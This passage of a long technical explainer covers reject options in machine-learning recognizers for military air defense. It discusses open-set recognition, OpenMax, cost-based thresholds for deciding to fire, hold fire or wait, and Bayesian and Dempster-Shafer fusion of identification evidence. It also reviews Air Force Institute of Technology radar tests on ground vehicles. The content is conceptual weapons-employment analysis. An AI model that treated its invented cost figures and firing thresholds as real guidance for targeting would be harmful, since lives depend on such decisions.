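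*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes models that learn only to tell types apart from models that also learn the overall distribution of the data. Most recognizers, including ordinary neural network classifiers, are of the first kind and support ambiguity rejects but not novelty rejects. A model that learns the distribution can support both, but when there are many measurements per target it needs either a very large training set or strong assumptions.

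In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of many newer methods. A score that measures uncertainty about which known label fits does not measure whether any known label fits. When they set thresholds for 14 image recognizers to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the recognizers also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

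Some familiar photographs contained several objects, so more than one label was correct, and the recognizers were about as uncertain about these as about unfamiliar images. The uncertainty scores separated the two groups only slightly better than chance, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A crew that sees only low confidence therefore can't tell whether the target resembles two known types or none.

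Unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones are especially hard for a recognizer to reject. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that, in one test on bird photographs, a recognizer accepted as familiar 16 percent of all unfamiliar images, but 44 percent of those for which its confidence was at least 90 percent.

### Open-set recognition

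Since at least 1985, engineers have proposed rejecting inputs that lie too far from the training data, according to Hendrickx and colleagues. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the idea its modern form by formally defining the problem. In open-set recognition, unlike closed-set recognition, types that were absent from training can appear in use, and the recognizer must either name a known type correctly or answer "unknown".

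Suppose a recognizer that cannot decline to answer distinguishes two jet engines by a single frequency, about 3,000 hertz for engine A and 5,000 for engine B. Training puts the boundary at 4,000. The recognizer would label a propeller aircraft that produces 100 hertz as engine A, and that frequency is much farther from the boundary than any real example of engine A. Many recognizers assign higher confidence to inputs farther from the boundary, so they would give this wrong answer more confidence than most correct ones.

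Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples "open space". They define a type's open space risk as a fraction:

open space risk = (open space that gets the type's label) / (all space that gets the type's label)

A good recognizer minimizes a weighted sum of this risk and its errors on the training data. For simple recognizers that divide the data with a flat boundary, Scheirer and colleagues add a second, parallel boundary. In the engine example, a second boundary at 2,000 hertz would limit engine A to the range from 2,000 to 4,000 hertz, and the propeller aircraft would fall outside it.

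They also require tests to include types that were missing from training, and they measure how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training types / (test types + types to identify))

If a recognizer trains on three fighters and the test contains only those three, openness is zero. If the test contains twelve types, including the three fighters, openness is about 37 percent. A high score on a test with zero openness is no evidence that a recognizer can issue novelty rejects.

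### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought the idea to neural networks with a method called OpenMax, which appeared at a conference in 2016. It replaces the softmax step and works on the raw scores:

1. For each type, average the raw scores over the training examples that the network named correctly. This gives a typical pattern. An F-14's might be a high score for "F-14", a moderate one for similar fighters and a low one for airliners.
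2. Measure how far those training examples lie from the pattern, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances. The curve turns any distance into a probability that an input is an outlier.
3. For a new input, measure the distance to the patterns of the highest-scoring types. Move part of each of their scores to a new entry called "unknown", with a larger part for a larger distance.
4. Apply the softmax formula to the longer list. Reject if "unknown" comes first, or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

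Suppose an unfamiliar drone gets raw scores of 6 for the F-14 and 1 each for the F-16 and Su-27. An ordinary softmax turns these into a probability of about 99 percent for the F-14. But a real F-14 also gets moderate scores for the other fighters, so the drone's scores are unusual for an F-14. In a simplified version of OpenMax that adjusts only the top score, an outlier probability of 90 percent would move 5.4 of the 6 points to "unknown". The softmax would then give "unknown" a probability of about 97 percent.

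Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from familiar categories, 15,000 from unfamiliar ones and 15,000 artificial images that neural networks misclassify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without a reject option. The gain over the softmax is useful but modest, about 4 percent of the images, and the test included artificial images, which OpenMax handles very well.

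The method often fails when an unfamiliar type closely resembles a known one. Bendale and Boult give the example of a new kind of shark, whose pattern may be too close to a familiar shark's to trigger a reject. The last step therefore keeps a threshold on uncertainty. In air defense, the method could fail in the same way on a new variant of a familiar fighter.

Researchers have adapted OpenMax to military-style sensor data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), for instance, uses a variant to reject radio signals from unfamiliar drones.

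### Current practice

Designers now commonly train a network to name types, then calculate a separate score for how familiar each input is and reject inputs that score below a threshold. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 combinations of five training methods and five scores, one of which was OpenMax.

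The best results on large tests came from simply adding an extra "unknown" class during training and filling it with examples of other objects. This method worked best with scores that account for the overall strength of the network's internal response, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce a weaker response.

Some more elaborate methods train the network to respond weakly to unfamiliar examples. If those examples resemble a known type, the network can end up responding weakly to that type too. Van den Bergh and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, using unfamiliar examples that looked like 1s and 9s. In the worst case, the networks correctly accepted only 58 percent of real 1s, compared with more than 96 percent of the digits that had no lookalikes. The same methods had done well on small tests, so a good result with a handful of aircraft types may not carry over to a library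 of hundreds.

Li and colleagues are less hopeful about an extra class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" examples. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known types. The two findings are compatible because van den Bergh and colleagues drew their unfamiliar training and test examples from the same large collection of photographs. Designers of an air defense recognizer can fill the extra class with airliners, birds and every foreign aircraft they have data on, but not with an aircraft that an enemy has kept hidden.

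A target type can also be in the library but unfamiliar from some directions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that when the library lacked radar images of a few vehicles at the test angle, the recognizer mistook most images of those vehicles for other vehicles.

### Fire, hold fire or wait

Chow's comparison of costs also applies to the decision to fire. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, given everything the crew knows. The crew can fire, hold fire and let the track pass, or wait for more evidence. Suppose that shooting a friend costs 100, a leaker costs 50 and waiting costs 5. Assume for now that waiting will settle the track's identity, so that the only cost is the delay. The expected costs are:

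- Fire: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- Hold fire: 50 × *p*
- Wait: 5

Waiting has a lower expected loss than holding fire if *p* is above 0.10, and a lower expected loss than firing if *p* is below 0.95, so the crew should wait when *p* is between those values. Even at *p* = 0.90, when the track is very probably hostile, firing has an expected loss of 10, twice that of waiting.

Waiting differs from holding fire because a crew that waits keeps collecting evidence and can still fire later. The two look the same to an observer, since nobody shoots in either case.

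The cost of waiting does not stay at 5. As an attacker gets closer, the crew may lose the chance to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses, and eventually the chance to fire at all. Chow's rule can accommodate this, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a reject cost that varies from one input to the next. In the example, the range in which waiting is best shrinks from both ends:

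| Cost of waiting | Hold fire if *p* is below | Fire if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 33.3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When the loss from waiting reaches 33.3, the range of *p* in which waiting is the best choice closes. Firing then has a lower expected loss than holding fire if *p* is above 0.667, and a higher one if it is below. In general, if shooting a friend carries a loss of *F* and a leaker carries a loss of *L*, the range closes at *p* = *F*/(*F* + *L*).

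### A reject expires

A scanned form that software rejects can wait until a clerk reads it, but an air defense crew can wait only so long on a rejected track. Suppose the recognizer rejects two tracks, and other evidence puts *p* at 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The crew should wait on both at first. Even if they learn nothing new about either track and the recognizer's output doesn't change, they should hold fire on the track at 0.3 once the loss from waiting exceeds 15, and fire on the track at 0.8 once it exceeds 20.

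A reject can also stop being worthwhile because no better evidence is coming. Suppose the next look will settle the track's identity with probability *q* and will otherwise add nothing. At *p* = 0.5, the immediate decision with the lowest expected loss is to hold fire, with an expected loss of 25. Waiting avoids that loss with probability *q*, so a delay that adds a loss of 5 is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.2.

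The same table works for any *p* once the penalty for delay is divided by *q*. If *q* is one half, a penalty of 5 becomes 10. If *q* is 0.15, it becomes 33.3, and the crew should decide at once, even if the attacker is still far away.

*q* depends on the reason for the reject. After a poor-input reject caused by a bad viewing angle, *q* may be high. After an ambiguity reject between two types with the same engine, *q* is close to zero for another look at the engine, so the crew should use the time to check a different source.

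These costs are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds a lot. If the aircraft at risk is a full airliner and shooting it down costs 1,000, the final threshold rises from 0.667 to about 0.95. If the attacker might also carry a nuclear warhead, and a leaker costs 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.09. Firing would then minimize expected cost even if the track were ten times as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. The law of war would not allow firing on those odds alone, and a weapons-tight order would forbid it while the track remains unknown. The calculation is useful for choosing among options that the law and the orders already permit.

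### A cost-based rule for labels

A Defense Department office commissioned similar work on how to label tracks from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999) calculates which label has the lowest expected cost given the available evidence. The paper does not represent the department's official position.

Ralston used five labels from an experimental system for Aegis ships, including the old "unknown-assume enemy". Each label has one cost if the track is really a friend and another if it is really hostile. Ralston stated the thresholds as ratios that measure how strongly the evidence points to an enemy. In the main example, nine out of ten aircraft are friendly, and the thresholds convert to these probabilities:

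| Label | Probability that the track is hostile |
|---|---|
| Hostile | Above 0.90 |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Unknown evaluated | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Unknown-assume friend | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Friend | Below 0.09 |

The thresholds depend on the costs and on the mix of aircraft. Sensor quality does not change them, but it determines how often the evidence is strong enough to cross one. With the mediocre sensors in the example, 88 percent of friends were labeled "friend", but only 13 percent of hostile aircraft were labeled "hostile". Another 65 percent of hostile aircraft were labeled "unknown-assume enemy".

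If 99 percent of aircraft are friendly, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the rule with the lowest expected loss never declares a track hostile. Even if all four of Ralston's hypothetical sources indicate an enemy, the probability that the track is hostile is only about 73 percent, below the 90 percent required for a hostile declaration.

Like the firing example, Ralston's method leaves a wide middle range in which the crew should not commit to "friend" or "hostile". But its penalties are attached to labels and do not account for time, so leaving a track unknown carries the same penalty at six miles as at sixty. In general only "hostile" leads directly to an attack, so the method does not determine what the crew should do when the 65 percent of enemy aircraft labeled "unknown-assume enemy" come close. A commander could enter new penalties as tracks approach,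 or add a separate rule for when the crew must stop waiting.

### Can anyone set the costs in advance?

A commander might reasonably object that nobody can say how many leakers are as bad as shooting down one airliner. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) acknowledges that the cost of a reject is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error, such as minutes rather than lives. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that the costs are usually unknown in practice. Ralston also expected the figures to depend heavily on commanders' subjective judgments about things like enemy payloads and the political consequences of fratricide.

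Designers can instead limit errors or rejects without assigning a penalty to each reject. They could require that no more than 1 percent of the names the recognizer gives be wrong, and have it name as many targets as it can within that limit. Or they could require it to name at least 80 percent of targets, with as few errors as possible.

But Franc and colleagues proved that both rules lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The recognizer accepts a name if the expected loss from error is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reaches a similar result for a cap on the number of rejects. Choosing a limit therefore implicitly sets a penalty for rejecting.

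A threshold for firing also implies a judgment about how bad each error is. If a commander refuses to compare lives but tells crews to fire only when they are 90 percent sure a target is hostile, the order implies that shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy through, at least when crews can no longer wait. A threshold of 99 percent implies a ratio of 99 to 1. If the commander finds the ratio absurd, the threshold is probably wrong.

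This reply is sound, but a fixed limit on rejects does not imply a fixed ratio between the harm of a reject and the harm of an error. Suppose operators can check only ten rejects an hour out of 100 tracks. On an easy day, the ten most doubtful names might each have at least a 2 percent chance of being wrong. On a confusing day, the figure might be 30 percent. The same limit implies that a reject is 2 percent as bad as an error on the first day and 30 percent as bad on the second, although nobody chose to change the ratio.

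The ratio is also of little use if the probabilities are wrong. If only 60 percent of the tracks that a system scores as 90 percent likely to be hostile really are, crews who fire at that score accept far more risk to friends than the commander intended. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee error rates without assuming a particular distribution of data. Such guarantees normally require new data to come from the same source as the data used to set the threshold, and a new enemy aircraft would break that condition.

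An implied ratio is not necessarily acceptable, but commanders can examine it before a crisis, when they have time to ask whether they would defend it. They can then set thresholds for different situations, such as an open air corridor or a mass missile attack, and specify how long a reject may delay a decision in each.

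## Combining a reject with other evidence about a track

The estimated probability that a track is hostile usually depends on the IFF query, the flight path, any radar or radio signals the aircraft gives off, and the recognizer's output. How a reject changes that estimate depends on how often the recognizer rejects each kind of aircraft.

Suppose a crew is trying to tell whether an aircraft belongs to their own side, the enemy or a non-aligned country. The first row of the table below shows the mix of aircraft they expect in the area. Each of the next four rows shows how likely one observation is for an aircraft from each group. All figures are hypothetical.

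| | Own | Enemy | Non-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mix of aircraft | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No valid encrypted IFF reply | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flying off the civilian air routes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Emitting a fighter radar signal that both sides use | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Poor-input reject from the recognizer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Result** | **21%** | **79%** | **under 1%** |

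The crew's software multiplies the numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of the three products. Deleting the reject's row would leave the percentages unchanged, because the recognizer was equally likely to reject an aircraft from any of the groups.

Other rejects can matter a lot. If the recognizer had reported that the engine signal fit both the Boeing 757 and the C-17, the aircraft would probably not be a fighter, and the crew would have to ask whether the fighter radar signal really came from the same aircraft. A reject can also change the odds that the aircraft belongs to a particular side if the recognizer rejects one side's aircraft more often than the other's.

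### NATO's Bayesian process

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities with new evidence. NATO's standard for combining identification evidence, STANAG 4162, is built on the same theorem. NATO has since replaced the 2009 edition, *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009). Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018) describes how Airbus implemented the process in naval and ground-based command systems. In outline, the software does the following:

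1. Attach each sensor report to a track.
2. Convert the report into a row of probabilities, like the rows in the table above, using figures that engineers prepared in advance.
3. Translate the rows into a common list of categories, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each split into civil and military.
4. Check whether any of the sources contradict each other.
5. Multiply the rows together and weight the result by the expected mix of aircraft.
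6. Choose the label with the lowest expected loss.

"Unknown" appears only at step 6, as one of the labels the software can choose. It is not one of the possibilities the software weighs, because every aircraft belongs to somebody. A reject enters at step 2, as one of several sources of evidence. The label can also change without new evidence, for example when the alert state goes from peace to tension and the software switches to a different table of losses.

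For step 2, engineers would normally need to know how often the recognizer gives each answer for each kind of object. For camera-based recognizers, Bodenmüller instead uses the output probabilities directly as a row. This is reasonable if the probabilities are sound, but the unfamiliar missile's 99 percent share for "F-14" would count as strong evidence of an F-14.

Multiplying the rows also assumes that the sources make their errors independently. If two recognizers work from the same radar echo, one misleading reflection can cause errors in both, and the software will count it twice. The 2009 standard has a chapter on such dependencies.

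Little public evidence shows how well the process performs. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000), describe a prototype that ran on simulated and live data in a German air control center. They found that imprecise starting figures caused no problem as long as the sensors were known and contributed something to the identification. But they give no error rates, and Bodenmüller could not publish results without disclosing restricted information. All three worked for companies developing such systems.

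### Belief in a set of types

Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to the Bayesian method, lets a source support a group of types without dividing its support among them. The amounts of support are called masses, and they add up to 1. After an ambiguity reject, an engineer might put a mass of 0.95 on the pair "757 or C-17" and the remaining 0.05 on the whole library.

A poor-input reject would put all the mass on the whole library. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination*, describe this as total ignorance. Combining such a reject with other evidence leaves that evidence unchanged.

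A Bayesian who knows nothing about an aircraft might instead give every type in the library an equal probability. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, regards this as a stronger claim than ignorance justifies. If a library contains nine fighter types and one airliner type, equal probabilities imply a 90 percent chance that the aircraft is a fighter, just because the engineers listed more fighters.

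The advantage of using masses disappears, though, when the software converts them to probabilities, which it has to do before anyone can make a decision. Farrell, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides the mass on each set equally among its members, which brings back the 90 percent. A Bayesian whose prior reflects a realistic mix of aircraft avoids the problem.

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the types the two sets have in common. If the sets have no types in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they add up to 1.

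### Zadeh's example

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which discarding the conflict leads to an absurd answer. The original was about medical diagnosis, but it works equally well with two recognizers, one that goes by engines and one that goes by shape:

| | F-16 | Su-27 | F-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine recognizer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Shape recognizer | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
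| Product | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Both recognizers give the Su-27 only a 1 percent chance, but each of the other two types gets a zero from one of them. When the two recognizers' figures for each type are multiplied, only the Su-27 has a product above zero. Scaling the products to sum to 1 then raises the Su-27 to 100 percent. Dempster's rule gives this answer, and so does Bayes' theorem if the three types were equally likely to begin with.

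The transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets introduced in 1990, omits the scaling. It leaves 0.0001 on the Su-27 and puts the other 0.9999 on the "empty set", which stands for none of the types on the list. Ristic and Smets (2006) applied the model to combat identification before Farrell did. Farrell prefers it because a real library may be incomplete, and the other two methods divide all the belief among the listed types even if none of them fits well. In *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, El-Mahassni gives a similar warning about software that identifies cyber attacks from a library of known ones.

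The crew will benefit only if their display shows the 0.9999 mass on the empty set. Farrell's formula for turning masses into probabilities ignores the empty set and scales up the rest. In this example it would give 0.0001 / 0.0001, so the reported probability of a Su-27 would again be 100 percent.

Zadeh's result also depends on the zeros. Suppose each recognizer gave 0.001 instead of zero to the type it had ruled out, and 0.989 to the type it rated most likely. The Su-27 would get about 5 percent, and the F-16 and F-14 about 48 percent each. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a software guide, reworks the medical version so that Dempster's rule favors the two leading diagnoses over the unlikely one by about 50 to 1. Engineers can therefore avoid the absurd answer by never letting a recognizer rule out a type completely. But the crew would see what looks like ordinary uncertainty between an F-16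 and an F-14, with no sign that the two recognizers strongly disagreed.

NATO's process has a safeguard against this. At step 4, the software flags any pair of sources if one makes a category very likely and the other makes it very unlikely. It also compares the combined evidence with the expected mix of aircraft, so it could flag a high-confidence "Su-27" result in an area where nobody expects one. Stroscher and Schneider write that their prototype detected contradictory sources reliably. In practice, the Bayesian method and the transferable belief model differ less than Zadeh's example suggests, because both can measure the conflict and with either one the measurement may not reach the crew.

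### What a conflict can mean

Smets allowed the mass on the empty set to mean either that none of the hypotheses is true or that the pieces of evidence conflict, so the 0.9999 does not show that the aircraft is a new type. Lefèvre and Elouedi give two reasons why one source might disagree with all the others. Its sensor may be failing, or it may be right because it has information that the others lack, as when only one sensor has a clear view of a target behind an obstacle.

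A Bayesian can deal with this by adding the missing possibilities to the list. Suppose 1 percent of aircraft are of a type outside the library, and that each recognizer outputs one of its three names at random for such aircraft. Suppose also that the figures in Zadeh's example are the chances, for each type in the library, that the engine recognizer outputs "F-16" and the shape recognizer outputs "F-14". After these two outputs, the probability that the aircraft is of a type outside the library is 97 percent, close to the transferable belief model's result.

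If each recognizer also has a 1 percent chance of being broken and naming types at random, the probability of "other" falls to 33 percent. The F-16 and the F-14 together get 65 percent, mostly because one recognizer may be right and the other broken. With this small change in the assumptions, the probable explanation is an equipment fault, whereas before it was almost certainly a new type. The transferable belief model gives 0.9999 in both cases, unless the engineers separately adjust for unreliable sensors.

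An explicit "other" category is therefore better when engineers can supply the probabilities it needs. Maintenance records may show how often a recognizer breaks, but it is much harder to estimate how it behaves with aircraft that nobody has recorded. Bodenmüller requires the list of categories to cover every possibility, and one example list has twelve entries, ending with "other air target". But the usefulness of an entry depends on the probabilities assigned to it. When a radar for moving ground targets reports a class with some probability, the Airbus software divides the remainder equally among the other categories. With that list, a report of "helicopter" at 78 percent would leave 2 percent for each of the other eleven, so "other air target" would get the same probability as "balloon".

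Conflict can also build up when the sources agree. If every source assigns a mass of 0.9 to the F-16 and 0.1 to the Su-27, the mass on the empty set under the transferable belief model is 18 percent after two sources, 41 percent after five and 65 percent after ten. Lefèvre and Elouedi therefore propose a rule that keeps the conflict only to the extent that the sources' reports differ. They tested it on artificial data, so its value for real tracks is still unclear.

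One of Farrell's examples makes this problem worse. A radar signal identifies a military aircraft with a certain confidence, and Farrell puts the remaining mass on the empty set. At 80 percent confidence, three such signals would leave 49 percent on "none of these", even though all three pointed to a military aircraft. The usual way to treat an unreliable source is to put the remainder on the whole list, which here would leave less than 1 percent uncommitted. Farrell treats weak evidence as evidence of novelty, which is the same error as confusing a poor-input reject with a novelty reject.

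### When two tracks cross

Evidence can also conflict because it belongs to a different aircraft. Suppose the crew has two tracks. The first is 90 percent likely to be an F-16 and 10 percent likely to be a Su-27, and the second is the reverse. The aircraft fly so close together that the radar cannot separate them, and when they move apart, nobody knows which is which.

According to Farrell, designers have traditionally handled this either by labeling both tracks "unknown", which throws away everything the crew had learned, or by leaving the old identifications in place, with a 50 percent chance that they are now on the wrong tracks.

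Farrell instead gives both tracks the same combined evidence. Dempster's rule and its unscaled version both assume that all the evidence belongs to the track, so they keep only what the sets have in common. After a crossing, only one of the two bodies of evidence belongs to each track, so Farrell's method keeps everything that either one allows. This gives a mass of 0.09 on the F-16, 0.09 on the Su-27 and 0.82 on "F-16 or Su-27". Each track is equally likely to be either type, but if the list is complete, both are certainly fighters. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013), in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, argue more generally that no single method of combining evidence suits every situation.

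If a new look at the second track again gives 90 percent for the Su-27, the Su-27's probability goes back to 90 percent. The calculation also leaves 9 percent on the empty set, although both types are in the library and every sensor is working.

A new look at one track can also help to identify the other. Farrell gives the example of an enemy aircraft and a civilian one that cross. Once a new look shows that one of them is civilian, the system can deduce that the other is the enemy. This follows only if the earlier identifications were certain. If each was independently 90 percent likely to be right, the deduction is 82 percent likely to be right, and there is an 18 percent chance that both aircraft are civilian.

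In another of Farrell's examples, an image taken at minute 70 reaches the system at minute 150, ten minutes after tracks A and B have merged. The software attaches the image to track A as it was at minute 70, then works forward through the merger, so the image affects the identification of both tracks. A late reject should go through the same steps, because it concerns the aircraft that the sensor saw at that earlier time.

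### Reporting a coarser type

In the crossing example, "fighter" is a more useful report than "unknown" and safer than "Su-27". A unit can already report this over Link 16 by entering "fighter" in the platform field and leaving the specific type blank.

Farrell gives a procedure for choosing how specific an identification should be. The software arranges the possible types in a tree, with exact types at the bottom and broader groups above them. It calculates the probabilities at each level, then reports the most concise level that doesn't lose too much information.

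In a trial with real evidence, the tree had 754 exact types. Maximum speed, maximum altitude and a friend-or-foe declaration narrowed these to 19, all about equally likely. Listing 19 types might overwhelm a busy operator. One level up, only two groups were still possible, and together they contained exactly those 19 types, so reporting the two groups lost no information. One level higher, a single group remained, but from Farrell's figures it must have covered about 57 types, three times as many as were still possible. That loss was well above Farrell's 5 percent limit, so the software reported the two groups.

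This works only if the types that sensors confuse are close together in the tree. The 757 and the C-17 use the same engine, but Farrell's simplified example tree puts civil and military airplanes on separate branches, and the only group that contains both is "air". A report of "air" would be true but almost useless. Even reporting the two branches would make fighters possible again, because they fall under "military". For this ambiguity reject, the software should name the two aircraft. Engineers could also build the tree around what the sensors can distinguish, with a group for large jets, though that might not match the categories that crews and data links use.

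### Four doubts and one word

Farrell lists four sources of doubt that identification software has to handle. One of them, uncertainty about which track the evidence belongs to, Farrell calls "ambiguity", a different meaning from the one in "ambiguity reject". Any of the four could leave a track labeled "unknown":

| Source of doubt | Example | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise evidence | The radar cannot see the engine's fan blades | Another look from a better angle |
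| Uncertain association with a track | An airliner and a fighter have crossed | A fresh identification of either aircraft |
| Conflict between sources | The engine and shape recognizers name different types | A sensor check, or a third source |
| Incomplete list | A clear signal fits nothing in the library | A visual inspection |

A recognizer's reject can reflect only the first and last of these, because it concerns a single set of sensor data. The other two arise when software combines reports or attaches them to tracks. A track can therefore be unknown even when every recognizer returned a type with high confidence.

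If the display shows only "unknown", a crew may choose the wrong response. They might wait for the aircraft to turn when a better view would only produce another novelty reject, or send a fighter to inspect a suspected new type when the reject came from a broken sensor.

In *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification* (2009), Krüger and Kratzke argue that users need to know how far they can rely on an identification. A percentage next to the label would help, but it would not tell the crew what to do, because "50 percent Su-27" could come from two tracks that have crossed or from a recognizer that cannot tell two similar engines apart.

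Other units know even less because, as Bodenmüller points out, Link 16 passes on only the final result, so the receiving unit cannot judge what it was based on. Bodenmüller would prefer units to exchange the rows of probabilities from each source. This need not take much capacity, because units can agree on the possible rows beforehand and send only a reference to the right one. A missile battery could then see that the warship's recognizer had a poor view and try its own recognizer from a different angle. It could also repeat the conflict checks, but it would still have to find out whether the track had crossed another since the ship collected its evidence.

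## Tests of reject options on radar data

To treat a reject as evidence about a track, engineers need to know how often the recognizer rejects each kind of target. They can measure this by testing it on familiar and unfamiliar targets. Between 2005 and 2009, several doctoral students at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a graduate school in Ohio, ran such tests. Their targets were ground vehicles, so the error rates may not apply to aircraft, but the same methods would work on an aircraft's radar profile.

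### The vehicles

The students shared a set of radar images collected at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The set has 724 images of each type of vehicle, taken from all directions (Turnbaugh, *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, 2009). The students converted each image into a range profile, which software can also use to identify an aircraft by its shape.

The library contained ten vehicle types. Five counted as hostile: a Scud missile launcher, a Smerch rocket launcher that is easily confused with it, a T-72 tank, and the radar and launcher vehicles of the SA-6 air defense system. The five friendly types were a Humvee, an M113 armored personnel carrier, an M-35 truck and two versions of the ZIL-131 truck. The students left five other types out of the library to test how the recognizer handled unfamiliar vehicles.

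Without a reject option, Turnbaugh's most accurate version identified 77 percent of 3,600 test profiles correctly. It labeled 194 of the 1,800 friendly profiles as hostile types and 137 of the 1,800 hostile profiles as friendly types.

### Limits instead of overall accuracy

Some of the other mistakes mattered less. If the recognizer labels a T-72 as an SA-6 launcher, a crew might choose the wrong weapon, but they would still be aiming at an enemy. Overall accuracy gives this error the same weight as mistaking a Humvee for a tank.

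A reject option makes accuracy even easier to misread, because the students' formula leaves out the rejects:

accuracy = correct names / (targets shown − rejects)

If a recognizer is given 360 tanks, rejects 300 of them and names 57 of the other 60 correctly, its accuracy on the tanks it did not reject is 95 percent, although it has identified only 16 percent of all the tanks.

Designers could instead assign a cost to each kind of error, as Chow's rule requires. But *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), a journal article on the approach that the students used, notes that the costs of confusing hostile and friendly targets are hard to quantify. The students therefore asked the user to set limits:

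- a maximum rate of critical errors, meaning confusions between hostile and friendly
- a maximum rate of less serious errors, such as confusing two hostile types
- a minimum share of targets for which the recognizer gives a name
- a minimum share of unfamiliar targets that it catches

The software then searches for the thresholds that give the best performance within those limits.

*Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (Albrecht, 2005) used this approach to compare two recognizers that could take several looks at a target. One compared the data with stored templates. The other used a hidden Markov model, which learns how one look tends to follow another. In some cases, the hidden Markov model met all the limits at 25 percent of the possible threshold settings, compared with 1 percent for the template method.

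If a designer tried 10,000 combinations of thresholds, about 2,500 would be acceptable with the hidden Markov model and 100 with the other recognizer. The larger acceptable region leaves more room for error when field conditions differ from test conditions, but it does not mean that the hidden Markov model was 25 times as accurate. Its best setting might be only slightly better than the other recognizer's.

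In *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, a thesis from the same institute, Kim (2008) argued for maximizing accuracy. In Kim's simulations, the most accurate settings typically also had the lowest cost, and Kim considered the costs very subjective. That argument is reasonable when the errors are about equally bad, but much weaker when one error means shooting down an airliner and the other means letting a small drone through.

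The limits have a similar weakness, though, because Turnbaugh's formula for critical errors adds friendly targets called hostile to hostile targets called friendly. With equal numbers of friendly and hostile targets, a recognizer could stay within a 5 percent limit while calling 10 percent of friendly targets hostile, as long as it never called a hostile target friendly. A commander who cares more about one of these errors should set a separate limit for each.

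### "Out of library" and "non-declaration"

As Turnbaugh describes it, Albrecht's test for unfamiliar targets added up the probabilities of the runners-up. If the best candidate has 90 percent and the next five share the rest, the total is 10 percent. Under this test, a total above a threshold suggests that the target is not in the library. But a high total is a sign of ambiguity, so the test, like Chow's rule, can miss unfamiliar targets.

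Friend's dissertation, *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, labeled a target "out of library" if it was unlike anything in the training data and gave it a "non-declaration" if it resembled more than one known type. These correspond to novelty rejects and ambiguity rejects, respectively.

For the out-of-library label, Friend used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a target is from the average for a type, relative to how much that type normally varies. If the measurements vary independently, the squared distance is

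*d*² = sum of ((measured value − average) / standard deviation)²

Suppose a T-72's profile has two bright peaks, each with an average strength of 10. The standard deviation is 1 for the first peak and 4 for the second. A profile with strengths of 10 and 14 has a squared distance of 1, so it looks like an ordinary T-72. A profile with strengths of 14 and 10 has a squared distance of 16 and is much more suspicious, although each profile differs from the average by four units in one peak.

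To set the threshold for each type, Friend's software ran the training examples through the recognizer and recorded the largest squared distance among those it named correctly. It labeled a new target out of library if the target's squared distance from its best-matching type exceeded that type's threshold. A single odd training example could therefore set the threshold for a whole type. Friend's method also allowed a lower cutoff, which would reject more unfamiliar targets but also more familiar ones.

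For non-declarations, Friend used entropy, a measure of how widely the recognizer spreads its probabilities:

*H* = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

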